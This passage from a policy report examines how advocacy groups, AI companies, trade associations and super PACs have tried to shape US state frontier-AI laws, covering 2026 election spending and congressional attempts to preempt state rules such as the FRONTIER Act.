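Encode's founder, Sneha Revanur, said in 2023 that its main funder was the Omidyar Network, billionaire Pierre Omidyar's philanthropic organisation. Tax documents for 2024 show that Encode received $125,000 from Hopelab, part of the same network, and $100,000 from the Heising-Simons Foundation, run by two major Democratic donors. Those were the latest documents available when the Examiner reported on Utah, so they do not show who paid for the 2026 campaigns.

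Secure AI Project does not publicly disclose its donors. Its chief executive, Nick Beckstead, spent seven years at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), which Dustin Moskovitz funds. Another senior staff member also worked there. These links make Moskovitz a plausible donor, but they do not establish that he gave the group money.

The Examiner mainly objects that liberal donors are influencing Republican legislatures. The donors' politics seem a weak objection to bills that a conservative family group and a Republican attorney general's office supported. Secret funding is a stronger objection, because legislators who do not know a group's donors cannot check whether those donors would profit from the rules it recommends.

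Trade associations are only somewhat more open. CCIA publishes a list of its members, but its letter to Nebraska did not name the companies that wanted LB 1083 stopped. NetChoice, which opposed the Tennessee bill, said in its testimony that its views were not necessarily those of its members. A company can therefore benefit from an association's opposition without having to defend it.

### How the companies' positions changed

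Open industry opposition fell sharply between California's two frontier AI bills. Google, OpenAI and Meta all spoke out against SB 1047 in 2024, according to Pluribus News, and 165 companies and organisations registered against it, according to the San Francisco Public Press. A year later, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed nine opponents of SB 53 and more than 50 supporters, including labour unions, child-safety groups and one frontier developer, Anthropic.

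Five of the nine opposed SB 53 outright, including a regional business association, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group, and two trade associations, Chamber of Progress and the Consumer Technology Association. The other four, including TechNet, CCIA and the California Chamber of Commerce, took the position "oppose unless amended", in which a group names the changes that would end its opposition. TechNet held discussions with Senator Scott Wiener before the final vote.

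Few records of those private discussions are public. Wiener's office told the Public Press that it could not say who had asked for which amendments. The Senate Rules Committee released letters to other committees but withheld any direct communications with Wiener or his staff, citing a legal exemption.

One exception is the narrowing of whistleblower protection. In the San Francisco Public Press article *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, Sunny Gandhi of Encode said AI companies had pressed Wiener's team on it because they feared leaks of trade secrets and bad publicity. Advocates disagreed about how much to concede. Gandhi said Encode took the companies' concerns seriously and wanted a balance, while The Signals Network, which represents whistleblowers and had supported an early draft, called the narrower version concerning.

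**Anthropic** gave Wiener's office technical assistance with SB 53, then endorsed the bill only days before it passed. In a letter to legislators, it praised the bill's reliance on disclosure and criticised the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to support SB 53, because the bill would hold competitors to practices Anthropic already followed. In 2026 it went further and supported SB 315 in Illinois, including the audit.

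OpenAI's position changed more than Anthropic's. While SB 53 was pending, OpenAI asked Newsom to treat companies that complied with federal or international frameworks as complying with state rules. Gizmodo's *California Lawmakers Once Again Challenge Newsom’s Tech Ties With AI Bill* treated this kind of statement as opposition, although OpenAI had not named the bill. Once SB 53 was law, OpenAI lobbied Hochul to bring New York's stricter RAISE Act into line with it. The following spring, it joined the negotiations over SB 315 and supported the result. OpenAI may have wanted a single standard throughout, with California's law becoming the most convenient option, but that does not fully explain why it supported an audit requirement that California's law lacks.

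Meta's position on SB 53 is less clear. Industry Insider counted the company among the bill's most vocal opponents. But TechCrunch's *Scott Wiener on his fight to make Big Tech disclose AI’s dangers* reports that a Meta spokesman said the company favoured regulation that balanced safety and innovation, and called SB 53 "a step in that direction". The spokesman's statement is better evidence of Meta's official view, but that view may not have been its whole strategy, since Meta was also funding super PACs to elect industry-friendly state candidates.

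**Google** took no public position on SB 53, but according to Gizmodo it belonged to trade associations that opposed the bill. In New York, Alphabet (Google's parent company) and Meta concentrated their lobbying spending on bills like RAISE, according to Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Spends Big on NY AI Regulation Lobbying* (2025). Google has been willing to publicly back a state AI law on chatbots and children, as it did with LB 1185 in Nebraska.

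**Andreessen Horowitz**, a venture capital firm that invests in AI startups, has been a more consistent opponent. It backs the American Innovators Network, a coalition of startups and investors that sent New York legislators a memo against RAISE in June 2025. According to Route Fifty's *‘Little tech’ lobby starts campaign against AI regulation bills* (2025), the network wrote that it supported rules for "genuinely high-risk AI applications" but that RAISE and similar bills threatened New York's position as a centre of innovation. Few early-stage startups could have spent the $100 million on training that brought a developer under the bill, but the bill also covered some distilled models, which gave small firms more reason to worry.

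The trade associations changed their positions less than the developers did. TechNet and NetChoice were still opposing the Illinois audit requirement after OpenAI and Anthropic had accepted it. Trade associations also represent companies that build no frontier models but might have to comply with the next AI law, so they have reason to resist a precedent that their largest AI members can accept.

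### Comparing the spending

Journalists are the main source for figures from state lobbying disclosures. The California figures below are from Piedmont Exedra's *Tech giants are spending more than ever to shape California politics* (2026). Two of the New York figures are from Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch*, and the third is from Field's *New York’s landmark AI safety bill was defanged* (2025).

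| Spender | State and period | Amount | What it paid for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | California, 2025 | Over $3.5 million | Lobbying on technology budget funding and generative AI |
| Anthropic | California, 2025 | Over $200,000 | Lobbying |
| OpenAI | California, 2025 | Over $155,000 | Lobbying |
| American Innovators Network | New York, 2025 | Over $250,000 | Contracts with lobbying firms |
| American Innovators Network | New York, from June 2025 | Over $100,000 | Online advertisements against RAISE and other bills |
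| Group of technology companies and universities | New York, late 2025 | $17,000 to $25,000 | Advertisements against RAISE |
| Encode and Secure AI Project | Nebraska, January to mid-March 2026 | Nearly $50,000 | Lobbying, excluding staff time |

The industry has far more money than the advocates. Google alone spent about 70 times as much in California in a year as the two advocacy groups spent in Nebraska in ten weeks. Large technology companies spent $39 million to influence California politics in 2025, according to Pasadena Now (2026). That total includes campaign spending and donations to nonprofits as well as lobbying, and it covers subjects other than AI. Spending in Washington is even higher. Issue One (2026), a group that campaigns against money in politics, found that 11 large technology companies and their trade associations spent $41.8 million on federal lobbying in the first half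 of 2026.

But none of these figures covers both sides in the same state, and the gap is smaller if only AI developers are counted. Encode and Secure AI Project together spent just under $20,000 a month in Nebraska, while OpenAI averaged about $13,000 a month in California. The Examiner called the Nebraska sum considerable for a state lobbying effort. It may have drawn more attention in Nebraska's small legislature, where the opponents sent no witnesses, than a much larger sum would have in Sacramento.

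Some company money went to supporting AI safety bills. Anthropic, which supported SB 53, spent more on lobbying in California than OpenAI did. It first registered to lobby in New York in July 2025, after the legislature had passed RAISE but while Hochul was still considering it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Spends Big for New York Influence in AI Regulation War* (2025).

Google's spending in California shows that the amount a company spends on lobbying is a poor guide to the results. Google spent $10 million in 2024 to defeat AI regulations and a bill to fund journalism, and Newsom vetoed SB 1047. It spent about a third as much in 2025, and SB 53 became law in a much weaker form. Newsom's objections and the changes to the bill explain those outcomes at least as well as Google's budget does. CalMatters (2025) reported that bills on data centres, chatbots and pricing algorithms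 were also weakened that year after heavy lobbying by technology companies.

### The cost of a patchwork and the cost of waiting

The industry's most effective argument is that 50 sets of rules would be costly to follow even if each were reasonable. A developer trains one model for the whole country, but each state can set its own definitions, deadlines and forms. CCIA warned Nebraska that companies unsure of their duties might limit features or withdraw services. NetChoice (2026) told Tennessee legislators that Congress might soon replace their law, wasting the money companies had spent to comply. NetChoice also argued that forcing a company to publish its judgements about risk could violate the First Amendment, which protects against some kinds of compelled speech.

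NetChoice weakened its case with the example of a Nashville health startup with a dozen employees and $3 million in funding, which it said would have to hire auditors. The bill's frontier rules applied to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, and its chatbot rules to systems with at least $25 million, according to StateScoop's *AI safety bill advancing in Tennessee was narrowed after White House feedback*. The startup would have fallen well below both thresholds. NetChoice made a stronger argument that small businesses could lose features if the large companies supplying them pulled back from Tennessee.

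The three enacted frontier laws are similar enough that the cost of complying with all of them is modest. The Nebraska bill would have raised that cost by adding reports on child-safety incidents and definitions that could change every year. The argument that state laws create a costly patchwork is therefore weak when a state copies California's text, but it becomes considerably stronger when a state goes further. This is awkward for advocates who want each new law to be stricter than the last.

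Advocates answer that waiting for Congress does harm too, and they most often compare AI to social media. A coalition that urged Newsom to sign SB 53 wrote that policymakers 15 years earlier had "failed to see what was coming", according to StateScoop's *Advocacy groups urge Newsom to sign California’s AI bill*. Michele Neily, a retired FBI agent who leads the Nebraska chapter of Mothers Against Media Addiction, made the same point to legislators from experience, saying that she had seen drug dealers coordinate over social media and that the platforms had been slow to hand over evidence.

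The comparison with social media works better for chatbots than for frontier models. Social media's harms built up over years, which left time for a late response, but the frontier bills concern single incidents that could kill dozens of people. Anthropic made a more direct case for acting on those risks in its letter on SB 53, writing that advances in AI "won’t wait for consensus in Washington". Thomas Woodside of Secure AI Project also argued for starting early, because nobody yet knows what most of the harms will be and disclosure rules produce the evidence that better rules would need.

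Kevin Frazier of the Abundance Institute, a Utah think tank, draws the opposite conclusion from the same uncertainty. He told Deseret News that states should not legislate from "speculative fears" and the experience of a few unrepresentative users, and that market pressure already makes companies fix their products quickly. Market pressure is a reasonable way to deal with a chatbot that upsets its customers, but it works poorly for risks that fall mainly on people who never bought the product, such as victims of a cyberattack.

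A state's risk in acting first depends partly on whether its law gives way when Congress acts. Doris told Tennessee's AI Advisory Council that the state's bill offered "a bridge to potential federal action", because officials could accept a comparable federal standard in its place. But that provision, like Nebraska's, covered only incident reports, so developers would still have had to publish a state safety plan. OpenAI had asked Newsom for more than this, and only Illinois has enacted a law that comes close to what the company requested.

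## Super PAC money in primaries and state races

AI company executives and investors, and the safety advocates who oppose many of them, also try to influence who gets elected. In June 2026, two rival super PAC networks spent more than $20 million on a House primary in Manhattan whose candidates included Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's RAISE Act in the state Assembly. Most of the money on public record went to congressional races. A smaller, poorly documented share went to candidates for state office.

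### The model that crypto built

AI donors copied their strategy from Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's main super PAC. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes how an industry using this strategy builds a very large fund, uses it to punish candidates who favour rules the industry dislikes, and gives money to allies and potential allies in both parties.

Crypto super PACs spent $132.9 million on 67 congressional seats in 2024, according to *A crypto and AI money guide to election night* (White, 2026). About $40 million of that went into Ohio's Senate race, where Sherrod Brown, a Democrat sceptical of crypto, lost his seat. Fairshake took credit for his defeat, and Brian Armstrong of the crypto exchange Coinbase said that "being anti-crypto is a good way to end your career". The super PACs also backed two other Democrats, Elissa Slotkin and Ruben Gallego, with roughly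 $10 million each, and both won.

A lawmaker who has watched a colleague lose to super PAC spending may avoid AI policy even if they never face an attack ad themselves, so one expensive defeat could influence many votes. Voters don't need to know that the spending is about AI, because the warning is aimed at other politicians, who read the campaign filings. Many of the ads that AI super PACs ran in early 2026 were about immigration, Donald Trump or health care, and the committees' names reveal little about their purpose. The Texas Tribune (2026) found that AI-linked groups with names like Jobs and Democracy PAC had spent more than $2.8 million supporting at least seven congressional candidates in Texas.

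### Leading the Future

Leading the Future, the closest copy of Fairshake, launched in August 2025 with $100 million in initial commitments. Josh Vlasto, one of its two leaders, was also a spokesman and strategist for Fairshake, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). The other, Zac Moffatt, founded the political consulting firm Targeted Victory.

Four people gave 99 percent of the $75.5 million that the main committee reported raising through the end of March 2026, according to Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026). Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, gave $25 million each. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife Anna gave $12.5 million each.

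Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single national standard for AI. It spends through Think Big, which supports Democrats, and American Mission, which supports Republicans. A third super PAC, Building the Future, promotes data centres and began running ads in mid-October 2026. The network also includes a nonprofit, Build American AI, which does not have to name its donors. Common Dreams reports that the nonprofit has opposed state regulation and urged Congress to adopt a White House framework that would preempt state AI laws.

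The network's payments are also hard to trace. In May the Campaign Legal Center (2026), a watchdog group, complained to the Federal Election Commission (FEC) that Think Big and American Mission were unlawfully concealing who received their money. The Intercept later reported that Leading the Future had routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations.

### Public First and Anthropic's condition

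Public First supports stronger safeguards and started a few months after Leading the Future, to counter it. Like Leading the Future, it has a PAC for each party, with Jobs and Democracy PAC for Democrats and Defending Our Values PAC for Republicans. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave Public First $1 million.

Anthropic has also given millions of dollars to Public First Action, a nonprofit associated with the network, on the condition that the nonprofit not spend the money on elections. Stan (2026), in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*, describes the contribution as restricted to policy education. The contribution may still help the super PACs indirectly, because a group whose policy work is already funded can put more of its other fundraising towards elections.

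Leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI have put large sums behind opposite views of how far states should be allowed to regulate AI, and candidates can hardly ignore who the donors are. Headlines about a war between the two companies simplify this, because Anthropic has barred the use of its gifts in elections, and the OpenAI-linked money in Leading the Future came personally from the company's president and his wife.

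### Meta's super PACs for state races

Only Meta, of the three big spenders, has built its operation around state offices. In August 2025 it announced Mobilizing Economic Transformation Across California, a super PAC to elect state candidates of either party who support the technology industry. A month later it added a national super PAC, the American Technology Excellence Project. Jenkins reported that Meta was prepared to put tens of millions of dollars into each. "We need state legislators who will champion our tech future," said Brian Baker, a Republican strategist who helps run the national committee.

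Advocates had far less money. Encode AI started a California-focused PAC in July 2025, and by September the PAC had about $120,000, mostly from individual donors.

### The New York 12th District primary

The Democratic primary for New York's 12th Congressional District, in Manhattan, tested the crypto model. Bores and his main opponent, Assemblymember Micah Lasher, were both state lawmakers. The district is safely Democratic, so the primary winner was almost certain to get a vote in Congress on whether federal law should override the RAISE Act.

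Leading the Future attacked Bores early, and by mid-February Think Big had spent $1.1 million on television ads and messages against him. Public First's Democratic arm responded with $450,000 in support, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026). In its May complaint, the Campaign Legal Center put the spending against Bores at more than $2.4 million. By the end of the race, that spending exceeded $8.1 million and Public First had spent about $15 million supporting him, according to *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026).

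An Emerson College poll in May showed Bores and Lasher about even. Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, won on 23 June. Governor Kathy Hochul, who had negotiated a weaker RAISE Act six months earlier, joined him at his election-night party. *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that Lasher told both camps to get lost.

News reports give at least four totals for the race because they count different groups:

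- Sledge counts $21.3 million from the two networks, for and against Bores.
- Sataua's figures for the same two networks add up to about $23 million. The small difference may come from the dates of the filings.
- Rogelberg's $27 million appears to include other technology donors who supported Bores.
- More than $40 million is the total for all outside groups, which made this the most expensive House primary of the cycle. It includes about $10 million that the former mayor Michael Bloomberg spent in support of Lasher.

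Bores lost even though his supporters in the AI world outspent his opponents there by nearly two to one, so the volume of AI money did not decide the race. Attack ads may be more effective per dollar than supportive ones, and in a close race $8 million of them could have made the difference. So could Bloomberg's money or Lasher's connections in New York politics. These influences can't be separated using a single race, so Bores's defeat doesn't prove that the attack worked.

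The result is even weaker evidence of what voters think of AI regulation, since both leading candidates supported it. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) also rejected the simple interpretation and doubted that future candidates would be scared away from safety positions.

Leading the Future kept Bores, who wrote a state AI law, out of Congress, but the seat went to another Democrat who had run on AI safety. The campaign against Bores took 43 percent of the $18.8 million that Think Big had spent on races by December, according to Transformer's *Think Big* (2026).

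### Rewards for allies in both parties

The network spent most of its other primary money supporting candidates it favored. Think Big spent between $1.1 million and $1.5 million on each of four Democrats: Jesse Jackson Jr. and Melissa Bean in Illinois, Ritchie Torres in New York, and Ben McAdams. Jackson lost his primary and Bean won hers. American Mission paid about $372,000 to air an ad for Chris Gober, an Austin lawyer who won the Republican nomination for an open House seat in Texas.

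AI companies and their executives also gave directly to candidates' campaigns, within legal limits. Citation Needed's *Elections*, part of a tracker by the technology writer Molly White, lists $108,887 for Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, and $104,300 for Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader. Both held safe seats, so the donors can't have expected to affect the outcome. They more likely wanted goodwill from the people who decide which bills reach a vote.

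### State legislative and governors' races

Super PACs that work on congressional races report to the FEC, and the main AI trackers draw on its records. *About This Tracker* states that Transformer's tracker covers only federal elections, and White's has the same limit. State candidates and committees report to state agencies, each with its own forms and deadlines, so the public figures are scattered and there is no reliable national total for AI money in state races. *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* (Chenoweth, 2026) describes efforts by both camps to influence some of these races.

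**Illinois** has the clearest record of Meta's spending. *AI PAC Independent Expenditures* (2026), an unsigned tracker using state and federal filings, found that the Meta committee Making Our Tomorrow was active in four Illinois races before the March primary. It reported that two Meta committees had spent $1.6 million by 6 March, and a later version raised the figure to $1.9 million. That is a small fraction of the tens of millions Meta had said it was prepared to spend, though the tracker may have missed some of the company's other state spending.

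**Florida** is the best-documented case of Leading the Future working at state level. The network moved $3 million to American Mission Florida, a state committee, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). A campaign website hostile to the industry, *Silicon Valley is spending $125 million to block AI safety laws*, lists about $5 million pledged to support the Republican Byron Donalds for governor. The pledge may not have been paid in full, and the $3 million may be part of it.

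California was the first target of Meta's state operation and one of four states where Leading the Future planned to start. The public announcements do not show how much either group went on to spend on legislative candidates. Encode's $120,000 would be useful in one or two legislative races, but it could not match a company prepared to spend tens of millions.

**New York and Ohio** were the other two states on Leading the Future's first list, along with Illinois. In New York, the large sums on record are for congressional races, against Bores and in support of Torres.

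In **Utah** the best-known gift came from the other side, Encode's $10,000 to Doug Fiefia.

Governors' races may be the best investment for a donor who opposes state AI laws. Gavin Newsom stopped SB 1047 with a single veto, and Hochul got the RAISE Act rewritten by threatening one. To get the same result in a legislature, a donor would have to win over dozens of members.

### Reconciling the national totals

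White has the most complete figure for congressional races, finding that AI super PACs had spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats by 3 November 2026. Most lower figures stop earlier or cover fewer groups. OpenSecrets, a nonprofit that tracks campaign money, counted $43.3 million around midsummer, according to the public radio station WYSU (2026). Chenoweth's figure of $55.5 million came from White's tracker in August. Sledge's $50.7 million covers only spending by Leading the Future and Public First in the primaries.

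Rouhandeh (2026), in *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms*, is harder to reconcile with White. In late October, Rouhandeh counted $29 million from pro-industry groups and $21 million from sceptical ones. That $50 million total is $29 million less than White's from a few days later. The Bores primary probably explains most of the gap. Rouhandeh names only two candidates with more than $1 million in support from sceptical groups, and Bores is not one of them. The pro-industry figure seems to cover only spending in support of candidates. Adding the $8.2 million spent against Bores brings it to about $37 million, close to the $37.6 million that Citation Needed records for the Leading the Future network.

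| Count | What it covers | Up to | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenSecrets, cited by WYSU | AI super PACs, congressional races | Midsummer | $43.3 million |
| Sledge | Leading the Future and Public First, primaries only | End of the primaries | $50.7 million |
| White's tracker, cited by Chenoweth | AI-focused PACs, federal races | August | $55.5 million |
| Rouhandeh | Pro-industry and sceptical groups, apparently without the Bores primary | Late October | $50 million |
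| White | AI super PACs, 68 congressional seats | 3 November | $79 million |

Fundraising totals differ even more. White's tracker showed that AI-focused PACs had raised $107 million by August, while the Tech Oversight Project's *Tracking Big Tech's AI Super PACs* (2026) already listed $237 million in June. The Tech Oversight Project, an advocacy group critical of the industry, follows 17 committees and also uses records from outside the FEC. The total of more than $140 million that Leading the Future announced in April covered all its affiliated groups, including the nonprofit, whose income does not appear in FEC filings.

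By White's count, $50.2 million of the $79 million benefited Democrats and $28.8 million benefited Republicans. White assigns each payment to the party it helps, so an attack on one Democrat in a primary counts as benefiting Democrats because it helps that candidate's rivals. The split is therefore not evidence that AI donors preferred Democrats. The spending for and against Bores comes to about $23 million, nearly half of the Democratic total.

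### What happened in November

After the primaries the two networks spent much less. Sledge found that only 5 percent of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October. In her guide, White reports that nearly three-quarters of crypto and AI money went to competitive races, but her figure includes crypto's $64 million in Ohio and counts close primaries, including the one Bores lost.

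Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats, and had just over $20 million left at the end (Stan 2026, *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Rick Claypool of the watchdog Public Citizen told Sledge that the companies had "underestimated how much the public despises the data center buildout". That hostility would explain the group's caution in close races, where an association with AI could hurt a candidate, but so would a wish to save money for later elections.

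The main exception was South Carolina, where Leading the Future's committees backed Darline Graham, a Republican appointed to her late brother's Senate seat in July. Estimates of the AI money supporting her range from $4.1 million to $4.8 million, some of which was spent on her primary runoff. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won 51.1 percent to 46.7 percent.

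The table lists the races with the clearest AI involvement, using figures from Sataua and from White's (2026) *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*. Some of the spending occurred during the primaries.

| Race | AI-related spending | Result |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | Leading the Future: up to $4.8 million for Darline Graham (R) | Graham lost |
| Montana, 1st District | Leading the Future: $590,000 for Aaron Flint (R) | Flint conceded |
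| North Carolina, 1st District | Leading the Future: $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (R); Guardrails Alliance, which wants stricter AI rules: $612,000 against her | Buckhout lost |
| Florida, 25th District | Leading the Future: $260,000 for Jared Moskowitz (D); Public First: $857,000 for Scott Singer (R) | Moskowitz won |
| Alabama, 2nd District | Public First: $960,000 for Rhett Marques (R) | Marques lost |
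| Colorado, 8th District | Public First: $600,000 against Gabe Evans (R); You Can Push Back, which focuses on AI regulation: $977,000 for Manny Rutinel (D) | Rutinel won |
| Nebraska, Senate | Public First: about $270,000 for Pete Ricketts (R) | Ricketts won |
| Michigan, Senate | Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative AI group: just over $1 million for Mike Rogers (R) | Rogers lost |
| Maine, Senate | Alliance for a Better Future: $810,000 for Susan Collins (R) | Collins lost |

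Party explains the results in the table better than AI policy does. Democrats gained at least seven Senate seats, and NBC projected that they would hold at least 258 House seats, their most since 1993, according to *What the shockingly large Democratic election sweep means for the tech world* (Friedman, 2026). Almost any group that had backed Republicans in close races would have done badly. Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", but two of the Republicans it backed, Singer and Marques, also lost.

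AI did matter to some voters, mainly because of data centres. Stan reports that voters rejected them in 40 of 41 ballot measures held the same day. Rouhandeh cites a Gallup poll in which seven in ten Americans opposed having one built in their community. But people can oppose data centres because of noise or possible increases in electricity bills without supporting incident reports and safety frameworks, and a state lawmaker could oppose them without having any view on frontier models.

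### Why win rates mislead

A spokesman for the super PAC Fairshake claimed victory in 86 of the 93 races it had entered in 2026, or about 92 percent. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, sorted Fairshake's races by how close they were expected to be. Its side won all 74 races where it had backed a clear or likely favourite, and 10 of the 18 competitive races. About half of the $154.5 million it spent went to losing candidates.

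The same problem affects any win rate for Leading the Future, because the group put most of its general-election money into safe seats. A committee can raise its win rate by sending small cheques to candidates who are certain to win. Across crypto and AI super PACs, White's guide counts 105 contests that were never in doubt and 44 that were competitive.

Looking only at close races excludes easy wins, but it still does not measure the effect of the money. A super PAC may pick candidates who were already gaining, or rescue those who were falling behind. Researchers would need to compare similar candidates who did and did not receive the money, but AI super PACs have been through only one election cycle.

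### Have the super PACs deterred state lawmakers?

No lawmaker appears to have said publicly that fear of a super PAC made them drop an AI bill. This is weak evidence that it has not happened, because a frightened lawmaker would probably keep quiet, and a decision not to introduce a bill leaves no record.

The legislators who have spoken publicly were already committed to regulation. Monique Priestley, a Vermont Democrat, and Fiefia, the Utah Republican, responded to the first super PACs in September 2025 with a joint statement that "America wins on AI by earning public trust, not by steamrolling statehouses". Fiefia introduced his frontier bill four months later. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) reports that Bores told The Intercept after his defeat that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI". He may be right, but a losing candidate has an obvious reason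 to look for a benefit in what happened.

Lawmakers' actions are somewhat more informative about the money's effect. Newsom signed SB 53 about a month after Leading the Future launched with California on its list. In 2026, legislators in at least six states considered frontier bills. Illinois was also on the list, and AI super PACs spent millions on its primaries in March. Two months later, the Illinois House passed SB 315, including its audit requirement, without a dissenting vote, so if the spending was meant to deter legislators there from voting for AI safety, it failed.

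Illinois is an imperfect test, however. OpenAI supported SB 315, so legislators who voted for it were not defying the company whose president had helped fund Leading the Future. The threat of super PAC spending could also deter legislators from proposing some provisions in the first place. The ban on releasing dangerous models disappeared from all three states' laws, but vetoes and negotiation are enough to explain that.

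La Shawn Ford, an Illinois state representative who had supported state bills to regulate both AI and crypto, ran for Congress in 2026. Fairshake, funded by the crypto industry, spent nearly $2.5 million against him, according to Fortune (2026). He won the primary in March and the seat in November. His case is only indirect evidence about AI industry spending, but it suggests that this kind of campaign can fail against a strong local candidate.

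If super PAC spending deters legislators, it probably deters them from writing frontier bills more than from voting for them. Leading the Future singled out Bores, whose name was attached to the RAISE Act, while Lasher could campaign on AI safety without becoming its target. Public First spent almost twice as much to defend Bores, which might reassure other legislators who want to write such bills, but one in an ordinary statehouse race could not count on that much support.

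Even Fairshake now frightens lawmakers less. *Crypto’s midterm spending spree stumbles as Democrats rack up big wins* (Lang and Price, 2026) reports that in September the Senate refused to advance the Clarity Act, the crypto industry's main bill, because of Democratic opposition. In November Brown returned to the Senate even though crypto groups had spent some $64 million to stop him. White argues that much of these groups' leverage in Congress came from lawmakers' fear of them, and that the defeats have weakened that leverage. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

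State legislators may not draw the same conclusion. Leading the Future's remaining $20 million is modest for a Senate race, but it is more than twice what the network spent against Bores, and it would go much further in cheaper state legislative races.

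## Attempts in Congress to override state AI laws

A company that dislikes a state's AI law can try to elect friendlier legislators there, or it can ask Congress to override such laws in every state. Members of Congress have repeatedly tried to pass an override since May 2025, but none has passed. The 2025 proposals would have blocked state AI laws without replacing them with federal safety rules. The main House proposals of 2026 included federal rules and would override fewer state laws.

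### The ten-year moratorium

House Republicans first tried to override state AI laws in President Trump's tax and spending bill, which the House passed in May 2025. The provision would have barred states for ten years from enforcing laws regulating AI models, AI systems or automated decision-making. The main exceptions were laws that made AI easier to deploy and general laws that treated AI like any other technology.

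Senator Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, led the effort in the Senate. He made the ban a condition on federal broadband money, which helped it qualify for a budget procedure that needs a simple majority instead of 60 votes. Opponents included state lawmakers, attorneys general, consumer advocates and some Republicans, according to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*. One of the Republicans, Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, negotiated a five-year version with Cruz that exempted some child-safety laws, then withdrew her support. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision.

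Opposition to preemption was weaker than that margin suggests. Cruz and John Thune, the Republican majority leader, voted for removal after the compromise collapsed, but a year later both were negotiating another bill to override state AI laws. The vote is better evidence that a ban without accompanying federal rules could not win a majority, even in a Republican Senate.

### The defence bill

Supporters tried again in the autumn through the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence policy bill. Congress passes it almost every year, so legislators often try to attach measures that would be hard to pass on their own.

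The Office of Rep. Matsui (2025) released a 26 November letter to both parties' leaders in the House and Senate. Its signers opposed any attempt to use the bill to revive a "sweeping moratorium" on enforcing state and local AI laws. California's privacy agency also objected, because a broad ban could cover privacy laws that involve AI, including the state's new rules on automated decisions. Its director, Tom Kemp, said the federal proposals "would rob millions of Californians of rights they already enjoy", according to IAPP's *Renewed push to preempt US state AI laws gains steam*.

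Republican leaders left preemption out of the final bill in December. Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws on 11 December.

### The White House framework

On 20 March 2026 the White House sent Congress recommendations for an AI law, calling for a "minimally burdensome national standard". The privacy group EPIC called the framework "light on protection and heavy on promotion of dangerous AI systems", Broadband Breakfast reported.

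The framework had no legal force, so it still had to be turned into a bill. Blackburn, who had helped sink the moratorium, released the first legislative text for a federal framework that year. It covered consumer safety, protections for children, online platform liability and intellectual property. MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* (2026) expected it to face significant hurdles in both chambers. The proposal that came to dominate the House debate focused on frontier models instead.

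### The Obernolte–Trahan draft of June 2026

On 4 June, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act for comment. Two more members from each party joined them. The draft would have preempted state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, but not laws on how people use or deploy them. In return, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have had to publish safety frameworks, with penalties of up to $1 million a day.

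Roll Call described a document from Trahan's office that listed some of the state laws the draft would affect, including a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data and part of another California law on watermarks. The frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized", meaning that Congress would take over their subject and state attorneys general could enforce the federal version. The draft did not distinguish this from preemption. The law firm DLA Piper also concluded in *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) that the draft could preempt all three laws, since they impose duties on developers.

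Preemption drew opposition from both parties. Representative Chip Roy, a conservative Texas Republican, called it a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. On 16 June, 104 Democratic state legislators, 98 Republicans and one independent asked Congress to remove it, according to Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026). Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), which lobbies for AI safety rules, ran advertisements in Massachusetts to pressure Trahan. Its president, Brad Carson, said the draft would turn the existing minimum in state law into "a federal ceiling".

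Some critics were open to a federal law but wanted better terms. The Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, called the draft the best attempt so far at a federal framework for frontier AI but said Congress should not pass it as written. It argued that a similar bill with narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers would be "an excellent first step".

### The FRONTIER Act

In July the sponsors moved in that direction by taking the frontier provisions out of the larger draft and making them a separate bill, according to Baeza Garcia (2026) in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. Obernolte introduced it as H.R. 9925, the Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act, or FRONTIER Act. One aim of the bill is to avoid a patchwork of state regulations, according to a summary from the sponsors cited in Ripon Advance's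 *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*.

The bill's federal duties go further than any of the three state laws. The text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), sorts companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations into three groups:

- All of them must report critical safety incidents and publish a report on each new frontier model.
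- Large developers must also publish and follow a safety framework and hire an outside auditor every year. A developer is large if, over the past 36 months, it took in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development.
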